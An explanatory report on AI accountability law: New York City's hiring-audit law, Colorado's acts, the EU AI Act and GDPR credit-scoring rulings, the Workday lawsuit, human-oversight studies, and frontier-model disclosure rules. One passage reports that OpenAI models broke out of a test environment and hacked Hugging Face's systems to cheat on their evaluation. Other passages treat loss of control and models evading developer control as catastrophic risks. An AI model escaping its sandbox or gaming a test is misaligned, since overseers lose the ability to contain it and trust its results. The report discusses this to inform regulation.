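In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how New York City had enforced the law in its first two years. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and it received very few.

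City officials checked 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. The city officials had not used their department's own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review did not cover employers that had published nothing.

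The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the auditors had identified. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The state auditors concluded that it had this power but rarely used it. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that produces Local Law 144 audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper gives the same main figures.

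WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. His early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions. The added resources could fix the helpline and the careless reviews, but they would not change the definition that lets employers decide the law doesn't cover them.

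### Why silence can be safer than publishing

If an employer publishes a ratio of 0.70 for a group, every rejected applicant in that group has the start of a discrimination claim. The city law does not shield employers from such claims in return for honest reporting, and an employer with a ratio above 0.80 can still be sued. The city's maximum penalty for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

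If an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that the city will fine it the full amount, its expected cost of staying silent is $5,475. If publishing a bad result would raise the chance of a $5 million discrimination settlement by one percentage point, the expected cost of publishing is $50,000, not counting the embarrassment. These figures are invented, but an employer's lawyers can easily conclude from their own figures that staying silent costs less.

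Some evidence suggests that employers do reason this way. Wright and colleagues report that, in interviews for a companion study, several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to post the audit. People in the business also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, failed the four-fifths rule. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two categories before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

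The law may have done some good out of public view. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs, and others may have questioned their suppliers before renewing a contract. Dropping the software made hiring fairer only if the recruiters who took over the work were less biased than the software, and the law does not require employers to measure recruiters' bias.

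Wright and colleagues would stop employers from deciding whether the law applies to them by covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. Both groups want a central public archive. Frontier developers would also have an incentive to stay silent if a law required them to publish evidence of dangerous capabilities but let them decide whether their models were covered.

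### Colorado's two laws

Colorado attempted a more ambitious law in 2024. Senate Bill 24-205 required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. It applied to consequential decisions, meaning decisions about people's access to things like work, housing, credit, insurance, education and health care. Most deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system at least once a year and tell the state attorney general if they discovered discrimination. A company that complied with the act would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

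To meet that duty, the retailer would have had to look for the effect of career breaks on women's rankings and take reasonable steps to address it, not just post a number. Businesses complained that nobody knew what "reasonable" would mean in practice. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it. In August 2025, legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and the AI company xAI later challenged it in court.

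Legislators then replaced the act before that date. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official bill history, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the new bill on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The new act drops the duty of care and the annual assessments.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or scoring people. This test is much broader than New York's, so the retailer could not avoid the law by giving interviews more weight. Developers must give deployers a description of the software's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data.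 Deployers must tell people that they use such software, but can do so with a prominent public notice.

The woman in 1,400th place gains more from the rules on rejections. Within 30 days the retailer must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the program played, and tell her how to find out more. She can have factual errors in her data corrected. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision and who must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the program. The retailer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may excuse it from reviewing many of the 1,800 rejections.

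These rights help most when the program has made a mistake about one person, such as recording a job she never held. They are weaker against bias. If the program correctly records her career break and lowers her score for it, there is no factual error to correct, and under the act she cannot demand correction of the score itself. The explanation she receives will not show that the program ranks women lower on average. A human reviewer might notice the career break and disregard it, but only for people who ask for a review.

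Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be corrected, it must give the company 60 days to do so before suing, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators set aside $46,190 for the work in the first budget year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on the explanations, corrections and reviews.

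Read literally, the act's timing clause postpones both the repeal of the old provisions and the start of the new ones until January 2027, which leaves the legal status of the 2024 duties unclear for the second half of 2026.

Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and the new act may help claimants who sue under that law. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as intended, but it cannot use a contract to make the deployer pay for the developer's own discrimination. Both must keep records for at least three years, and a claimant's lawyer could request them in a lawsuit.

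### The AI Act's rules on data

The European Union intervenes earlier, when a developer is choosing the data used to train a system. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must record where the data came from and what it is supposed to measure. The developer must also examine the data for the biases the Act covers and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

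Even if the maker of the hiring program has accurate records of twenty years of managers' careers, those records show whom shops promoted in the past and represent today's applicants poorly. The duty to state what the data measures would also have helped in the American hospital case, where the developer used medical spending as a stand-in for illness.

The Act does not set an acceptable impact ratio or specify whether systems should have equal error rates or equally reliable predictions across groups. It leaves much of this to technical standards that are still missing. The duty does not apply to hiring software until December 2027.

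Testing for bias requires data about the people it might harm, as the gaps in the New York audits show. European data protection law makes this difficult because it generally forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so the retailer's supplier could check how women fare without an exception, but it would need one to check how ethnic groups fare.

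The AI Act allows a developer to use sensitive data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, delete it once the bias is corrected, and record why it was needed. These are sensible precautions, given how the Dutch tax authority used its data on nationality. The 2024 text gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments widened it. But the permission is only useful if people supply the data, and many applicants prefer not to tell an employer their ethnic origin or state of health.

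### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American test case on hiring software relies on the older discrimination statutes. Many large employers use Workday's human resources software to process job applications. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

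Workday argued that it was not the employer and did not make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let Mobley seek out other applicants aged 40 or over who wanted to join the age claim. The group could be very large, since Workday had told the court that its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

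The case grew again in June 2026, when the judge refused to dismiss further claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These included claims of disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is headquartered in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge found this "odd", since the company's reasoning would expose it to the laws of all 50 states and of countries around the world (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

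None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated. To win on disparate impact, the claimants must identify a practice that causes a disparity, which is difficult when thousands of employers use the same software with different settings. But a court can order Workday to hand over its records, whereas the Cornell students could only search employers' websites.

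## How rules on transparency and accountability work

Derek Mobley had to go to court for any chance of learning how Workday's software had treated him. Transparency rules are meant to let people and officials get such information without a lawsuit. The most detailed rules are European, and credit scoring is the best example of how they work because the EU's highest court has ruled on it twice since 2023.

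Suppose a woman applies online for a €10,000 loan to buy a car. The bank asks a credit agency, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments, to assess her. The agency's software gives her 540 points. The bank turns down almost everyone below 600, and she receives a refusal within a minute. Two laws matter to her: the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Between them they provide for four kinds of transparency, each with a different recipient:

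| Recipient | Main rules | What the recipient gets | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant, before the decision | GDPR Articles 13 and 14; AI Act Article 26 | Notice that software makes the decision or helps to make it | 2018; December 2027 |
| The applicant, after the decision | GDPR Article 15; AI Act Article 86 | An explanation | 2018; August 2026 on paper |
| The bank and the regulators | AI Act Articles 11 to 13 and 27 | Technical documentation, logs, instructions, an impact assessment | December 2027 |
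| Chatbot users and audiences | AI Act Article 50 | Disclosures and labels | August 2026 |

Notice is the easiest of these to provide and the least informative. Under the GDPR, a company that fully automates an important decision must tell people that it does so, how the process broadly works and what the consequences may be. Banks usually put this in a privacy policy that few applicants read. The woman will not learn from the notice why the bank refused her, but without it she might not know there is a score to ask about.

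### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. In practice the article bans such decisions with three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

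In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an argument that credit agencies had made, that the article did not concern them because lenders made the decisions. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

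The German court that heard her case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain anything to OQ, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the agency calculated the score. The ruling makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies, and the Court left the German judges to decide whether German credit law supplied one.

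The Court did not define "strongly". The bank in the example refuses almost everyone who scores below 600, so the agency's score very likely counts as a decision. If loan officers weighed the score against the applicant's salary and savings, and often lent to people with low scores, Article 22 probably would not apply. A European court will look at how often the bank departs from the score, whereas New York employers judge for themselves how much their software influences a decision.

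It has been unclear whether Article 22 will stay as it is. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* reports that the Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law on 19 November 2025, separate from the amendments to the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states left this change out.

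### What a company must explain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Yet the score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

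Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and the agency appealed on grounds of trade secrecy. An Austrian court ruled against it in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, then decided that the agency had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK had to sue again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive her own data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also thought she should receive a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

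The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language, so that the person understands which of her data it used and how. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow either. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated. The Court suggested that a national judge might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

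A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The company can no longer simply refuse. Austrian law had denied access as a general rule where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

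### What the refused applicant can do

In the example, the agency might now have to tell the woman that her file contains an unpaid phone bill of €80 and that she has lived at her address for only eight months. She would have scored 615 without the bill, and 570 with the bill but three years at the same address. She therefore knows that she was refused the loan because of the bill, and that living at the same address for three years would not have been enough to get it.

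If she paid the bill, she can have the record corrected and apply again. If she didn't pay because the bill went to an old address, she can explain that and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. She can also complain to the data protection authority or sue. The bank may still refuse her, because these rights don't entitle her to a loan.

Credit agencies have some room to choose which explanation they give. Dozens of changes might have lifted a rejected applicant's score above 600, and an agency that would rather not discuss its use of postcodes can cite her phone bill instead. Her own file also won't show whether the software underrates immigrants or single mothers, because she would need other people's scores to compare. The expert in CK's case wanted to provide a list of such scores. The Court left access to other people's data to be weighed case by case, so an applicant who suspects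 discrimination will usually need an authority or a judge to make the comparison.

The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, due to apply from 20 November 2026, covers some of the cases that Article 22 leaves out. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review whenever a check of their creditworthiness involves automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid that right by having a clerk approve each refusal. The directive does not cover people rejected for a job or a flat. Colorado's new act, which provides for notices and reviews, is closer to a general rule for important decisions.

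### The AI Act's duties on records and oversight

The AI Act places duties on the agency and the bank before anyone applies for a loan. Credit scoring is one of its listed high-risk uses. The agency, as developer, has four main duties:

- Under Article 11 it must draw up technical documentation before it sells the system, covering the design, the data, the tests and the results. The documentation has to be good enough for an authority to judge whether the system complies. Under the amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026, smaller companies may use a simplified form.
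- Article 12 requires a system that automatically logs events while it runs, so that someone can later reconstruct what happened.
- The instructions required by Article 13 must tell the bank how accurate the system is, where it tends to fail and how to interpret a score.
- Article 14 covers human oversight. The agency must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it. The article specifically mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine recommends.

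The bank must then assign the oversight to staff with the training and authority to do it. Deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months, though banks keep them with the other records that financial law requires. Disputes like these can last much longer than six months. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. The bank would have to describe how it will use the scores and how often, which groups they will affect, what harm they could do, who will oversee them, and what it will do if things go wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It would have to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but would not need its approval. This duty covers public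 bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders, and life and health insurers. It would have applied to the Dutch tax authority's benefits model, but does not apply to an ordinary retailer that ranks job applicants.

The 2026 amendments make the assessment easier to write. A bank may reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire for banks to fill in. This will save work, but it may also encourage banks to treat the assessment as a form-filling exercise.

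The woman who wanted the loan receives none of these documents. She has to rely on Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, which entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right also covers decisions that a person makes based on the software's output. It could therefore help her even if the bank's loan officers were involved enough in the decision to put it outside Article 22.

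It is unclear whether she can use Article 86 yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended dates, which do not postpone Article 86, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. A bank's lawyers could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so the bank has nothing to explain. They could also cite the exemption for older products, which, read literally, exempts a private company's existing, unaltered scoring system from Article 86. Neither argument affects her GDPR rights.

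### Disclosures and labels since August 2026

European banks welcomed the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*), but from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. This duty comes from Article 50, probably the part of the Act that most people will notice. If the woman had asked the chatbot on the bank's website about her refusal, it would have had to identify itself as an AI system, unless this was already obvious.

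Article 50 also requires developers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output in a form that other software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, which are generated or altered images, sound or video that people could mistake for the real thing. They must label AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. They must also tell people when a system tries to read their emotions or sort them by biometric traits.

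The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began. A voluntary code of practice had come out in June, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a notice from the IDPC, Malta's data protection authority. The law firm Faegre Drinker explains that developers who follow the code should use several layers of machine-readable marking, and that fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

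It is too early to say how well the labels work. They depend on the honesty of whoever publishes the content, and a fraudster who clones a voice to rob a pensioner will not label the recording. Machine-readable marks are more promising because the developer applies them, although people can sometimes remove them or use a model that doesn't add any. The chatbot's disclosure does not help the loan applicant understand her 540 points.

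### Whether human reviewers catch errors

The GDPR, the AI Act and Colorado's act all rely on a person to correct the software, which works only if that person notices when it is wrong. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) calls this reliance on people a "human oversight paradox", because the rules demand human control over systems designed to act on their own.

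In one experiment, radiologists mostly failed to catch wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with these suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The sample was small and reading a scan differs from reading a loan file, but the participants were trained specialists who could examine the evidence directly.

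Other results are less discouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gives the same advice. They found no sign of this among 605 participants in the first experiment, 904 in the second or 1,345 civil servants in the third. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from a computer or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which had given Dutch officials good reason to be careful. The experiments did not test whether people spot mistakes, but they suggest that reviewers may be too willing to accept advice in general, in which case a warning about computers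 won't help much.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a real technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk to children when someone calls a child-protection hotline. The fault caused the software to show staff some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the recommendation. They had also heard the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could compare the score with other information.

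Reviewers' information and time probably matter more than their job titles. A loan officer who sees only a score of 540 and a recommendation to refuse has no basis for disagreeing, whatever authority the bank has given her. If she also has the applicant's bank statements and twenty minutes, she may find any mistake. Legislators who want reviews to work should specify what reviewers see and how much time they get. Ben Green (2022), who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, went further and argued that agencies should have to show that the oversight works before they rely on it. The AI Act does not require a bank to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

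### Whether explanations help people contest decisions

Showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports on 3,800 participants who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated each price, while others saw only its answer. Those who saw the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates. But people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to deal with. This supports the Court of Justice's view that a formula is a poor explanation.

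There is less evidence about the people affected by algorithmic decisions. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita et al., 2023) presented 267 participants with a loan application that an algorithm had decided. Explanations made them feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The study measured opinions rather than successful appeals. This limit is important because an explanation that makes a wrong refusal feel fair could discourage someone from challenging it.

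The best numbers on corrections come from a 2012 report by the US Federal Trade Commission, though they concern access to data rather than explanations of logic. In the study, 1,001 consumers went through their credit reports with a trained helper. Of these, 262 found at least one potentially serious error, and 206 got a credit agency to change something. The change altered 129 people's credit scores, and about 5% of all participants moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

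A fair number of people can correct a score if they see the data behind it and have help. Most applicants have no helper, however, and the study had no comparison group of people without one. The line about the unpaid phone bill is probably more useful to the woman in the example than any explanation of the agency's statistics.

### Accountability as a chain

Holding someone accountable for a mistake takes more than information. It requires a duty that someone can breach, a record that shows whether they breached it, a body that checks the record, and a consequence for a breach. If any of these is missing, the others achieve little. New York City had a duty and penalties, but its complaints rarely reached the department responsible for checking. In CK's case, the regulator and the courts did their jobs, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce a final ruling.

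These rules are harder to apply when many companies share a system. Before the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency knew how it had calculated the score, but the lender was considered to have made the decision, so neither had both the duty to explain and the means to do it. The Court fixed this for cases where the lender relies heavily on one score. The problem returns if a bank combines three agencies' scores with its own model and no single score is decisive.

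The supply chain is longer if the bank takes a general-purpose AI assistant and uses it to assess loan applications. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, the bank has then changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the duties of a developer, even though it has never seen the training data. Under the 2026 amendments, the assistant's original developer must give the bank technical documentation, disclose known weaknesses and provide access for testing. The European Union also made breaches of these duties punishable by fines. But a developer owes none of this help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the bank responsible for a system it cannot properly inspect. The bank's best protection is not to use such a product for lending.

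Checking is also harder because each bank sees only its own complaints. A fault that produces 500 wrong refusals across 50 banks may look like ten unrelated mistakes at each. Equality bodies might detect the pattern, and they can ask for documents that companies keep under the Act, but the 2026 amendments send those requests through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. Equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, so how much this slows them down will vary by country.

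A shared system also makes errors worse for the people it wrongly refuses, because every bank that uses it may refuse them. Suppose four banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four refuse the same good applicant is one in 10,000. If all four use the same score in the same way, the chance is one in ten. Each bank's error rate is the same in both cases, but a thousand times as many good applicants are refused by all four. The rights to notice, explanation and review apply to one decision at a time, so they would not reveal the difference. Someone would have to compare outcomes across the banks, and none of the AI Act's duties on an individual bank requires that.

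### A decision, a person and time to appeal

The loan refusal suits these rules because it happened at a definite moment, but much of what AI systems do doesn't. If the bank's advertising software never shows the woman its cheapest loans, she won't know what she missed and has nothing to contest. An AI agent that runs a company's purchasing may put a supplier out of business through thousands of small steps in a week, none of which significantly affects anyone on its own.

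The rules on notice and explanation also work only when the company can identify the person affected. A bank knows who applied for a loan. But if a developer's model gives someone useful advice on growing a dangerous virus, the developer has nobody to notify, and the eventual victims have no file to request and no decision to appeal. Labels on generated content do not depend on identifying anyone, but they only show an audience where the content came from.

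Enforcing the right to an explanation can also take years. CK was still trying to get hers more than five years after a court ruled that she was entitled to one. She could look for another phone contract in the meantime, but someone who cannot rent a flat or get medical treatment cannot wait as long.

The duties on documentation, logging and testing apply even when no one has been harmed, which is why proposals for more disclosure by frontier developers usually build on them. Human oversight could also apply to catastrophic risks, but only if the overseer can recognise the danger and stop the system in time. The Allegheny County staff could check a suspicious score against a family's history, but a person overseeing an AI system that works faster than she can read, on a problem she does not fully understand, may have no comparable way to check its work.

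## The case for extending disclosure and audit to catastrophic risk

A developer that tests whether its model could help someone make a virus produces much the same material as a credit agency: test results, logs and a list of known weaknesses. Outsiders see only what the developer decides to show them. Some reformers want governments to treat this material as the AI Act treats the credit agency's, by requiring developers to record it, publish part of it, show the rest to officials or independent reviewers, and report accidents quickly. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws along these lines, and the leading bill in the US House of Representatives takes the same approach.

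### Why begin with disclosure

Part of the argument is that governments don't yet know enough to do more. A legislature that wanted to ban models above a certain level of danger would have to define that level, and most of the relevant evidence is inside a few companies. If those companies had to record how much their models help novices with laboratory work, which safeguards they added and how often users got round them, then after a few years officials could compare the test results with what went wrong and set a limit they could defend in court.

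This assumes that smaller failures come before the large ones, and some smaller failures have already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were undergoing. The office of Lori Trahan, one of the House bill's two lead sponsors, said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". An aviation regulator would want to know about a comparable near miss even if no one was hurt.

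There is also a political argument. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of US state bills with international rules and voluntary industry frameworks, finds that the strictest state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Several developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them adds little work, but it makes abandoning those promises harder when a competitor is about to release a better model.

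Supporters can also point out that the frontier laws improve on New York City's hiring law, which leaves employers to decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The frontier laws mostly identify models by the amount of computation used to train them. A developer knows that number, and outsiders can often estimate it, so it is harder for the developer to claim that the law doesn't apply.

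### The EU threshold and Article 55

Engineers estimate training computation by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^25, operations.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model in the example exceeds this threshold, so its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as carrying systemic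 risk.

The Act uses computation as a proxy for high-impact capabilities. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) explains that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as models improve, while the computation threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

Once a model is in this category, Article 55 adds four duties to the documentation that every developer of a general-purpose model must keep:

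- The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harmful things.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level.
- It must record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrections, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

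The second duty goes beyond disclosure, since a developer that described a systemic risk accurately but did nothing about it would be breaking the law. But the article does not specify how much mitigation is enough. On 10 July 2025 the Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, to fill in the details. Signing is voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

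That chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence (attacks on computer systems); and harmful manipulation (the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale). Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights.

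*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious use, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against it. Most of what EU law provides on engineered pandemics is therefore in a voluntary document.

### One model under the Code of Practice

Before it sells its model, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the developer in the example must write a safety framework that explains how it will judge risks and who in the company is responsible. It then works through the following steps for each risk, shown here for biological weapons with invented numbers.

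1. **Identification.** The developer describes how the harm could come about. In one scenario, a person with an undergraduate degree in biology uses the model to grow and release a known virus.
2. **Analysis.** The developer reviews the scientific literature and tests the model. It gives 80 volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, and lets half of them use the model without its safeguards. Of the 40 without it, four succeed (10%). Of the 40 with it, 14 succeed (35%). The developer then has to estimate how likely and how severe the real harm would be.
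3. **Acceptance decision.** The framework already contains a limit: the model may not more than double a novice's chance of success, so the success rate may not exceed 20%. The Code requires a safety margin, and the developer has chosen to treat anything above 16% as a failure. At 35%, the model fails.
4. **Mitigation.** The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, adds a second program that screens conversations, and limits some biological functions to laboratories it has checked. It repeats the experiment with the safeguards on, and six of 40 volunteers succeed (15%). It also tightens security around the model's parameters, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.
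5. **Report.** The developer sends the AI Office a model report with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. This is normally due by the time the model goes on sale.

The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so the developer can release the model the day it submits the report. The developer must then watch for signs that its estimate was wrong and update the report. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified ones and found none.

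In this example, one more successful volunteer would have raised the rate to 17.5%, and the model would have failed the developer's 16% cut-off, so much depends on the quality of the test. The developer also chose the cut-off. Another company could allow success rates to triple and, if it gave reasons that the AI Office did not challenge, release a more dangerous model under the same Code. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this much discretion for developers, along with industry's influence on technical standards, could weaken the rules.

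The Code sets firmer deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face hack appears to fall under the five-day deadline, provided the Act covered the models involved at that stage of their development.

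The public sees little of this because signatories send their model reports to the AI Office. They need to publish only summaries, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California relies much more on publication. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model in the example would fall below it. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

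The statute defines catastrophic risk in deaths and dollars. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
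- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

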